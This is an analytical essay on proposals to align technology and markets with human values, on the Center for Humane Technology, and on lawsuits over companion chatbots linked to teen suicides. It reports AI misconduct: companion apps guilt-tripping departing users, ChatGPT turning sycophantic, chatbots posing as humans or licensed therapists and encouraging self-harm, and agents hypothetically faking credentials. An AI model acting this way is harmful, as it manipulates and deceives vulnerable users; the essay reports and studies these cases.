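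According to later University of New South Wales research described by Donaldson (2026) in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, platforms don't need to addict people if they can make leaving worse than staying. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with limits suggests that self-control also matters, and a student could easily have both problems.

These results support Edelman's complaint about menus. Nobody can choose "no TikTok for any of us" on a phone, so no record of use can show that people want it. The results give less support to his claim that preferences are the wrong kind of information, because the economists found the trap by asking about preferences and attaching dollar amounts, without learning anything about what the students find meaningful. Edelman told The Jim Rutt Show that an ideal menu might collect information about values. This experiment only added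 an option that the market doesn't offer, which was enough to reveal the trap but can't show what the students would like to do with the free evenings.

### A different app store, and trains of spaces

Edelman's first redesign is an app store that leaves the pile of strangers in place. It would keep a list of a few hundred common sources of meaning that people lack. For each one a user cares about, it would record whether she has friends to share it with, where it might fit into her life, and which hard steps are in the way. In his example, the store recommends an app called Matter to him because he wants intellectual community. Later it asks whether he is finding both companions who share his interests and questions he is deeply curious about.

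Apple could rank Matter by such answers. Users could also add them up into a report card on Apple's recommendations and compare it with Facebook's. The report card is the better idea, because usually only a recommender's owner knows how well it works. But if Apple wrote the questions, it would be grading its own recommendations. Edelman suggests that outsiders such as insurers could reward recommenders that keep people healthy and fulfilled. He also expects that software will eventually guess people's sources of meaning and just ask them to confirm. That would remove much of the protection against manipulation that a careful interview offers.

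His more ambitious redesign is the "space train", a series of groups that make something together, improve it and pass it on. He takes the idea from breakdancing circles, where the dancers are also the audience, and from science. A scientific paper moves from its authors to advisers, reviewers, and then conferences and reading groups. People at each stage judge it by shared standards, and most of them also write papers.

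On TikTok, this would mean people post into groups. In one of his examples, a group called "Solace and Wisdom" replies to videos by people having a hard time. The writer John Green shows the group a draft in which he talks to a crying woman about an Emily Dickinson poem. Members can suggest changes or tag the draft with the qualities they look for, and the tags help it reach other groups and perhaps the woman herself.

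This would probably produce kinder replies than competing for likes does. But a tag is also a score, and friends could trade tags as academics sometimes trade citations. Edelman complains that pressure to publish and collect citations has damaged science, so science, his main example of a space train, shows that one can decay. He also hasn't worked out how to pay people. Margaret can charge for a pizza, but it isn't clear what share someone should get for improving the third line of Green's draft. He hopes data on who contributed will help. He says he has no plan for getting large companies to change, which he thinks would take a vast cultural shift.

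### Paying suppliers for results

*Market Intermediaries*, published by the Meaning Alignment Institute in June 2025, proposes that an AI agent represent many buyers at once, agree with a supplier on what a good result would be, and pay according to the result. A few hundred people could start such a scheme without permission from a platform such as TikTok. Some airlines already pay for maintenance by the hours an aircraft can fly, and some insurers pay doctors according to their patients' health. The Institute thinks such contracts are rare elsewhere because results are hard to define and expensive to check, and because one side usually knows more than the other. It expects AI interviewers to make it affordable to assess results such as a better friendship.

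Suppose Leila wants to learn enough Portuguese to follow her husband's grandmother's stories, and an AI tutor costs $20 a month. An intermediary would work roughly like this:

1. Leila joins, and the software interviews her about what she hopes for and what has helped her before.
2. It puts her in a group of 10,000 people who want to talk to relatives, separate from those who need a certificate for a job.
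3. Tutoring companies bid for the whole group. Each names a floor price for poor results and a ceiling price for excellent ones. A confident company offers a wide range and a cautious one a narrow range.
4. The intermediary chooses a company by its bid, its confidence and its past results.
5. It interviews the learners again later, scores the results and pays the company, which may need a loan or insurance in the meantime.

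The Institute doesn't give a payment formula. A simple one, for a floor $F$, a ceiling $C$ and a score $s$ between 0 and 1, would pay this much per learner:

$$F + s\,(C - F).$$

Now suppose the company is considering sending learners nagging reminders. The reminders would keep 5% more people signed up, but learners would spend their time on easy exercises to make the reminders stop, and the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

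| Contract (invented figures) | Monthly revenue without reminders | With reminders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription, $20 | $200,000 | $210,000 | +$10,000 |
| Cautious bid, $18 to $24 | $216,000 | $220,500 | +$4,500 |
| Confident bid, $10 to $34 | $244,000 | $231,000 | −$13,000 |

Only the confident company loses money by sending reminders. With a floor of $18, leaving them out would pay better only if the ceiling were above $30. An intermediary that accepts narrow bids would therefore bear the full cost of interviewing people and still reward the wrong feature.

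Suppliers have good reasons to bid narrowly, though. One reader of the proposal pointed out that results often depend on the customer: a gym can't make its members turn up or train properly. Similarly, if the grandmother falls ill and the visits stop, Leila may learn less even with a good tutor. The Institute hopes to manage this risk by pooling many customers, but pooling helps much less with a doubling of airfares that reduces visits for all 10,000 learners than with random misfortunes that affect only a few.

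### Who checks the results?

The intermediary would check the results itself. To keep intermediaries honest, the Meaning Alignment Institute wants each to be an audited non-profit with an open method of assessment, and wants several to compete for users. Competition could backfire if people choose an intermediary the way they choose an app, by its price and how pleasant it is to use. Intermediaries would then depend, like other businesses, on customers who choose in a hurry.

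Suppliers would also try to raise their scores without helping anyone. The Institute mentions repair shops that might bribe customers for good reviews. More subtly, a tutoring company could discourage slow learners until they leave before the final interview. The proposal cites work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to explain why checking must be cheap. If it isn't, suppliers go back to working on whatever is easy to measure. But a cheap check can be easy to fool, and it is harder to interview someone well about whether their life is going better than to count flying hours.

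Even honest customers can be wrong about how much a product has helped them. A reader discussing the proposal in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter cited a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers in the experiment thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down, and they had no reason to exaggerate the benefit. Leila might similarly overestimate her progress in Portuguese. The intermediary could also have a Portuguese speaker mark a recorded conversation, but no such test exists for whether an evening brought two friends closer.

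The same reader doubted that an intermediary could tighten its standards later, because once Leila is used to her tutor, the company can threaten to leave and take her with it.

### The 200-person trial

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, a request for $185,000 on the funding website Manifund, proposed testing the idea on people's social lives. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that could do most human work.) Software would start with groups of 12 to 20 people, find out what was missing from their lives and suggest things to do together. It would then do the same for 200 people, with $20,000 to spend on them, and the researchers would compare the outcome with participants' ordinary consumer spending.

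The comparison favours the software because the software spends $100 of someone else's money on each person, and an outing with friends will usually seem more meaningful than a gas bill. A fairer test would include a second group who get $100 each to spend as they like.

Austin Chen, who helped fund the project, would rather have seen a tool that 200 people found useful enough to pay for than a research paper. Oliver Klingefjord replied that the Institute planned a for-profit spin-off as well, but that investors can force a company to settle on a product too early. His plan is hard to reconcile with the later proposal that intermediaries should be non-profits. Chen's test also returns to revealed preference, since it would judge an alternative to the market by whether people buy it. The test is still a reasonable minimum, because if people who have tried the software for months won't pay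 a few dollars for it, the Institute should want to know why.

The project got its funding, and Klingefjord wrote that work was well under way. In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an early version. The app asks users what they would find meaningful to do with a particular friend, suggests small activities, and tries to help schedule time together. The Institute said it would add contracts once this worked well, so nobody was yet paying suppliers by results. It doesn't appear to have published findings from the 200-person trial. According to the funding request, a trial of this size would attract few cheats, but cheating could ruin the system later.

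### What prices already know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices coordinate people in a way no planner can. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Each acts on local knowledge that nobody could collect in one place, such as which of its products could use another metal.

This objection applies to some writing about the "meaning economy." Meaning Labs' *Meaning Economy Research* predicts that "a kind of planning mechanism" based on flourishing will start to replace capitalist markets. Software with data on everyone's sources of meaning would still need to be told that the good guitar teacher has hurt his wrist and that the hall's roof leaks.

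Market intermediaries do better because the teacher still decides what to bid and can raise his price when he has fewer hours to offer. AI collects information about whether a lesson did any good, which prices convey poorly, and leaves most of the rest to the suppliers. Leila's circumstances are harder to capture. She may be too tired to study this month, in which case she would cancel an ordinary subscription. An intermediary should let her do the same without asking why.

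### Full-Stack Alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues apply the same criticism to AI, including AI that does exactly what its operator wants. A trading program might follow every financial rule and still exploit gaps in the rules, and a company run entirely by AI might do nothing but raise profits. In a social network, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues call this chain from users to markets and governments the "stack", and they argue for aligning all of it with what people value at the same time. They also warn that if companies and governments no longer need people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, they could neglect them, as some states that live on oil revenue already neglect their citizens.

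According to the paper, information is lost partly because of how economists and programmers represent what people want. Utility functions, which give every outcome a number, and preference orderings both leave out people's reasons, so a society that stops accepting slavery looks like one whose tastes have changed. Both also represent shared customs poorly. Applause, for example, shows appreciation for a performance only because everyone understands it that way.

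Economists have proposed repairs, such as leaving out choices people make under addiction or without enough information. The paper argues that somebody must first decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and that they can't work that out from any ranking of options. This is right, but the paper's own approach has the same problem, because someone has to decide which of Leila's reasons for learning Portuguese belong to a good life and which are only means to something else.

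AI developers increasingly use ordinary text instead, such as an instruction to "be helpful". If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Text also allows slogans, and people can fight over what a word like "harm" should mean once a model depends on it. Edelman said on The Jim Rutt Show that the constitution Anthropic used to train its Claude models relied on such undefined words. His complaint may no longer apply, because Anthropic has since published a new constitution, which the Meaning Alignment Institute discussed in February 2026.

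Thick models of value would restrict what can count as a value or norm, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Something might count as a value only if it is part of living well and not just useful for something else, or as a norm only if a community follows it. A new value might also have to correct a fault in an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect, which explains when to favor honesty and when to favor tact.

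Attentional policies are one such model. Another, by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, deals with norms. As Edelman describes it, software infers people's goals from what they do, then looks for moments when they set those goals aside. For example, a driver in a hurry who stops at an empty junction is probably following a rule. A robot could learn how to behave in a German sauna the same way.

A values card would help with the exam. It might have the chatbot look for the step where the student got stuck and for what she can already explain, which is much clearer than "be helpful". But the card is also text that a language model has to interpret. Edelman accepts this and says he isn't against using text, only against using it without a theory of how much needs saying. So a card differs from plain text only in degree, and it doesn't offer the formal guarantees that the paper criticizes plain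 text for lacking.

The paper also overstates the evidence for its best-tested example, the moral graph, by presenting the trial's 89% figure as agreement that both the process and the output were fair.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Edelman and colleagues insist that they specify the form a value takes and leave its content to each person. The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, asked how they could avoid smuggling in their own values. Edelman replied that a good model should be able to express the values and norms people already recognise, but not things that are clearly neither, such as the words "purple flamingos".

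That test catches obvious mistakes, but the difficult cases lie in between. The paper excludes "acquiring wealth" as only a means to something else. This seems reasonable for a wealthy banker, but less so for a woman who grew up poor and sees saving as part of looking after her children. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant concludes that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. But some people do want to live as long as possible, as Spencer Greenberg had pointed out to Edelman, and an assistant built on this theory might keep steering them towards an answer that fits the theory.

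A market offers crude protection against this because customers can buy something without justifying their choice. An intermediary keeps some of that protection if people can leave whenever they like, but a government would be harder to leave. The authors imagine AI representatives that use people's recorded values to negotiate over matters such as a new power plant, faster than residents could organise a meeting. Residents who disagreed might find out only after the deal was done. The authors list as an open question how such representatives could stay legitimate while acting too quickly for people to supervise them.

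### Does this help with AI alignment?

Rutt told his listeners that Edelman's subject was quite different from what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean by AI alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that developers can't reliably control what a very capable AI will try to do. If they are right, a better description of human values doesn't help much, because training could still produce a system that pursues something else.

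Edelman and his co-authors would answer that control isn't enough, since their paper begins with an AI that obeys its operator perfectly and still does harm. Both sides can be right, because a safe outcome needs an AI that does what it is told and people or institutions that tell it to do good things. Besides addressing who instructs an AI, Edelman and his co-authors want assistants to act on users' values. They say it is still unknown whether values gathered in interviews can reliably guide an AI, and how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares would want those questions answered first.

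Rutt also worried about AI agents that lie. In one of Edelman's examples, the owner of an event space near Berlin cares about sustainable farming, so his agent offers a discount to a group that teaches it. Rutt thought other people's agents would invent a history of farming workshops and create fake websites to match. Edelman agreed that such a system would need reputations and ways to vouch for people, but said many researchers were already working on these, so his team could focus on neglected problems. Dividing up the work is sensible, but the lying isn't a separate problem here, because a discount for good values lets people save money by pretending to have them.

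Edelman worries more that an agent that buys for tens of thousands of people could become very influential, and that someone might copy the idea without the audits. He told Rutt that his group thinks about this constantly and has several defences in mind, but he did not claim that they would work.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also blames markets for arms races between AI companies and between countries. Intermediaries seem unlikely to do much about those, since a government that fears a rival's weapons won't stop building its own because its citizens have a better way to buy services. The proposal is more relevant to chatbots that people use for company or advice. If a lonely user pays the same subscription whether or not she makes friends, the company has little financial reason to help her make them. A contract that paid the company more when she made friends would give it a reason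 to help.

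## The Center for Humane Technology and the chatbot lawsuits

The Center for Humane Technology took up AI in early 2023, when companion chatbots were only a small part of its argument. It later advised lawyers for a mother whose son had fallen in love with a chatbot. During the same period, Joe Edelman's group was working out how to pay companies for helping lonely customers make friends.

### "The AI Dilemma"

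In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Tristan Harris says people inside the major AI labs called him in January 2023 about an arms race between their companies. In another interview on the site, he says he and Aza Raskin then interviewed the "top 100 people in AI" and turned what they learned into a talk, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them when they gave a version of the talk before OpenAI released GPT-4.

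*The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology's summary of the talk, describes social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. The Center argued that humanity lost because social media companies' business models rewarded maximum engagement. It described language models as the second contact, and said companies were releasing them to the public instead of testing them safely over time. The Center wanted AI's makers to bear the burden of proof about its dangers.

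The Center used a shaky statistic when it said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey that contacted more than 4,000 people, fewer than 200 of whom answered the question.

The talk also covered chatbots for children. Raskin tested Snapchat's recently added chatbot, My AI, by posing as a 13-year-old girl with a much older boyfriend, and it responded encouragingly. Harris and Raskin predicted that a "race to intimacy" would follow the race for attention. But in a television interview that month, transcribed in a forum post titled *Video Link*, Harris worried mainly that a "race to deploy" would make companies reckless.

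### From attention to attachment

The prediction about intimacy extends Harris's older argument. Companies compete for attention with feeds that show a person posts she can't stop looking at. A chatbot can also reply to her, use what she told it last week and write that it missed her. If she starts to confide in it, she has a reason to come back even when its replies are dull. A rival app may work just as well, but it won't have a record of what she said about her divorce. Companies therefore have an incentive to compete for her emotional attachment as well as her time.

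The best evidence for this comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the time, the app replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the app replied this way. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these tactics would raise $p$, the chance of continuing on impulse. One of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of them, so a company can build a companion without them.

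Chatbots can also become flattering without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People evidently like agreement in the moment, so training a model on their ratings makes it more agreeable.

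### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. In October 2024, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

*Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's account, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. The character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's romantic interest. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In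 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, and he exchanged affectionate messages with the character shortly before he died.

Garcia's lawyers blamed the app's design. The features below come from the court's order and from Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024). The last column gives one possible remedy for each.

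| Feature | What Garcia's lawyers alleged | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human mannerisms | Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and displayed dots as if they were typing | Leave these out |
| Denying that they are software | Many characters insisted that they were real people | Have every character admit it is a program when asked |
| False credentials | One character posed as a licensed therapist | Block professional titles |
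| Realistic voices | A voice feature made users feel they were talking to a person | Offer children text only |
| Sexual role play | Characters engaged in it with minors, and could do so even when their creators had forbidden it | Check ages and block it for children |

Garcia based much of her case on strict product liability, under which a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Her lawyers alleged that the app's design was unsafe, that a safer design would have cost little or nothing extra, and that the company had failed to warn children and parents.

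The lawyers also had to show that an app counts as a product. They pointed out that Character.AI mass-markets identical copies, and that Shazeer had called it a "product first company". Section 230's protection for what users post was another potential obstacle. Users can create characters by writing a name, a description and a greeting, but the lawyers argued that Character.AI's own model generates everything a character says after the greeting. The character's creator can't read its conversations.

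The complaint also includes figures that complicate the argument about attachment. Character.AI cost about $30 million a month to run, while its roughly 139,000 subscribers paid $9.99 each, or about $1.4 million a month in total. Each would have had to pay about $215 a month to cover the costs. An extra hour of conversation therefore cost the company money and brought in little directly. Garcia's lawyers argued that the founders benefited anyway, because users' conversations helped train a model that Google licensed in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024. This is plausible, since investors often pay for heavy use long before it is profitable. But this incentive differs from that of a company selling advertisements, and changing how a chatbot charges its users wouldn't necessarily remove it.

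### What the Center did in the case

The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* calls the organisation an "expert consultant" to Garcia's lawyers, and a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project describes it similarly. The Center was neither a party to the case nor Garcia's counsel. The complaint names the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project as her lawyers.

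The Center says it taught the lawyers how the technology worked and researched the design of Character.AI and similar apps. It also helped shape the public argument and discussed the case with the European Commission and a conference of state attorneys general. By June 2025 it had counted more than 150 news stories about the case. Camille Carlton of the Center and Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain issued statements together when the judge ruled.

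So the Center was both a technical adviser and a campaigner for the same side. It says its research showed that Sewell's experience was not a one-off. That may be right, but the case never went to trial, where the companies' lawyers could have challenged the research. The Center also says that the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in 2025 directly reflect the attention such cases attracted. Garcia probably deserves much of the credit for that attention. She told a Senate subcommittee that September about her son's death and said the company had designed its chatbots to replace human relationships (Garcia, 2025).

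### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects other media. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she allowed claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

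According to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that such words are speech. Courthouse News summed this up as a finding that language models are not speech, but Conway left that question open.

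She also accepted the product-liability theory, within limits. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as treating the app as a product where claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a defect. A character that tells a boy to stay faithful is harder to classify, because the company designed a system that produces such sentences, but the harm comes from what the sentences mean.

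Free-speech groups objected to the ruling. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal, FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate that chatbot output might not be speech. These groups have good reason to worry, because if the First Amendment didn't apply to chatbots at all, a state could try to forbid them to criticise its governor. But even if chatbot output is speech, companies wouldn't be immune from every claim, since courts punish fraud even though it also consists of words.

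In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope. But the ruling is influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as extending to chatbots the design-based reasoning that courts had used for social media.

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before a trial, so nobody proved that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court decided whether its output was speech. Character.AI settled five cases that year, according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026).

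### Raine, Kentucky and Gemini

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

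More than 100 suggestions might show that the safeguards worked, or that the conversations should have stopped much earlier. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable during long conversations. That is a serious weakness in a product that people confide in for months, but it doesn't establish what caused this death.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 with many of the details blacked out, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. A syndicated report on NDTV says the state accuses the company of putting engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and quotes chatbots insulting users and encouraging self-harm in 2025. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI didn't immediately respond to these details, though it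 has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it had no role in developing the company's products.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce the alleged behaviour when he tested the app. This is weak evidence against Kentucky's case, because the company had added safety measures since 2025 and one tester can easily miss rare behaviour.

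The most recent of these suits involves a general-purpose assistant. CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop* reports that the parents of a girl known as Emma sued Google on 2 November 2026. They say she started using Gemini on her school laptop at 13, discussed suicide with it, and got its help hiding her feelings from her family. Her parents found out after school software flagged a document she had written. Google said it was reviewing the claims and had consulted medical and academic experts on features that direct young people to support. It moved the case to federal court two days after the parents filed it.

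### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new protections for children and suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes later additions, including a notice after an hour on the platform and a separate model for under-18s that limits sensitive content. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

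In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as memory and voice. The week Emma's parents sued, Google said it would turn Gemini off by default for students' school accounts.

These changes are voluntary, and a new owner could reverse those at Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Forty attorneys general warned in a filing that the company's limits for minors were incomplete and that a buyer might remove them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

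CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app in December, while Disney won a technology licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says the app's sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, and that the buyer is committed to Character.ai's safety standards. A bankruptcy judge still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The sales would raise about $45 million in cash for a business that investors once valued at $1 billion, so there may be little money left to pay people who sue over past harm.

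### Companion chatbot laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring people to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

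An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use. This was the part closest to Harris's argument, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill, because he feared it would amount to banning many chatbots for minors.

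The reminders deal with deception, but people can become attached to something they know is software. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, some users pleaded for its return and described losing a friend, though they knew it was a program. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so plaintiffs wouldn't have to win that argument in each state. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. The 40 attorneys general were still describing Character.AI's limits for minors as voluntary that October, which suggests no federal ban was in force.

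### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

The lawsuits concern a few terrible cases and don't show what companionship with a chatbot does to most people. In March 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

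People assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so the results don't support a simple warning against personal conversations. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

In every group, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the trial. That result drew a lot of attention, but the researchers had randomised the kind of conversation and not its length, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average person lonelier than they would have been without one.

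Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the Center's argument in trials with 3,532 people, published in December 2025. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and became most attached to it, but a month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. This is roughly what the Center would predict, because a company could increase attachment without improving anyone's life. But the trials also found no general collapse in wellbeing.

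In a 2026 study, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had about 300 first-year students exchange daily messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry, for two weeks. Only those who messaged another student became noticeably less lonely. New students badly need friends nearby, and a fellow student can become one, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound.

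Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. Over a week of daily use, people repeatedly felt less lonely after a conversation, mainly because they felt heard. These findings are compatible with the disappointing longer trials, since a person may feel better every evening after a chat and still be just as lonely a month later if nothing else in her life has changed.

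The benefits may be larger when a chatbot has a clear purpose. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, participants with depression who used the therapy chatbot Therabot saw their symptoms fall by an average of 51% over four weeks, considerably more than those on a waiting list. Clinical experts helped build Therabot, and staff watched for emergencies. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can verify those accounts, but a complete ban would do some harm if even some of them are true.

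The risks may also fall on a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. At that rate, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two such users.

### What liability law can reach

Liability law works best when a chatbot does something that nobody could reasonably defend. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 because one of its characters allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. In a case against OpenAI, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when it wasn't (McGuireWoods, 2025). If these allegations are true, a court can identify the defect, and the company can fix it without deciding what else a chatbot should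 say.

Proving the cause of a suicide is much harder. Sewell's parents had taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and a jury would have had to decide what part the app played. Lawsuits also come after an injury, and people may learn little from a settlement about how to prevent the next one.

The law is even less useful when a conversation is legal and harms nobody. Suppose Yusuf, a 71-year-old widower, talks to a chatbot every evening, and one night he complains that his brother never calls. One chatbot might agree that his brother is selfish, and Yusuf would spend a pleasant hour talking to it about his late wife. Another might ask when he last called his brother, and the conversation would end after ten minutes because Yusuf decides to call him.

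Both chatbots tell Yusuf that they are AI, and neither injures him, so a jury would have nothing to compensate. California's law would treat them the same. Yusuf might give the first one a better rating. Choosing between them requires some idea of what he wants from his evenings and his relationship with his brother, which is the kind of question the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to answer with its moral graph. The second chatbot isn't always right either, because his brother may be cruel, or Yusuf may just want to talk about his wife that night.

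A company worried about lawsuits might prefer a third chatbot, which responds to any mention of her death with the number of a helpline.
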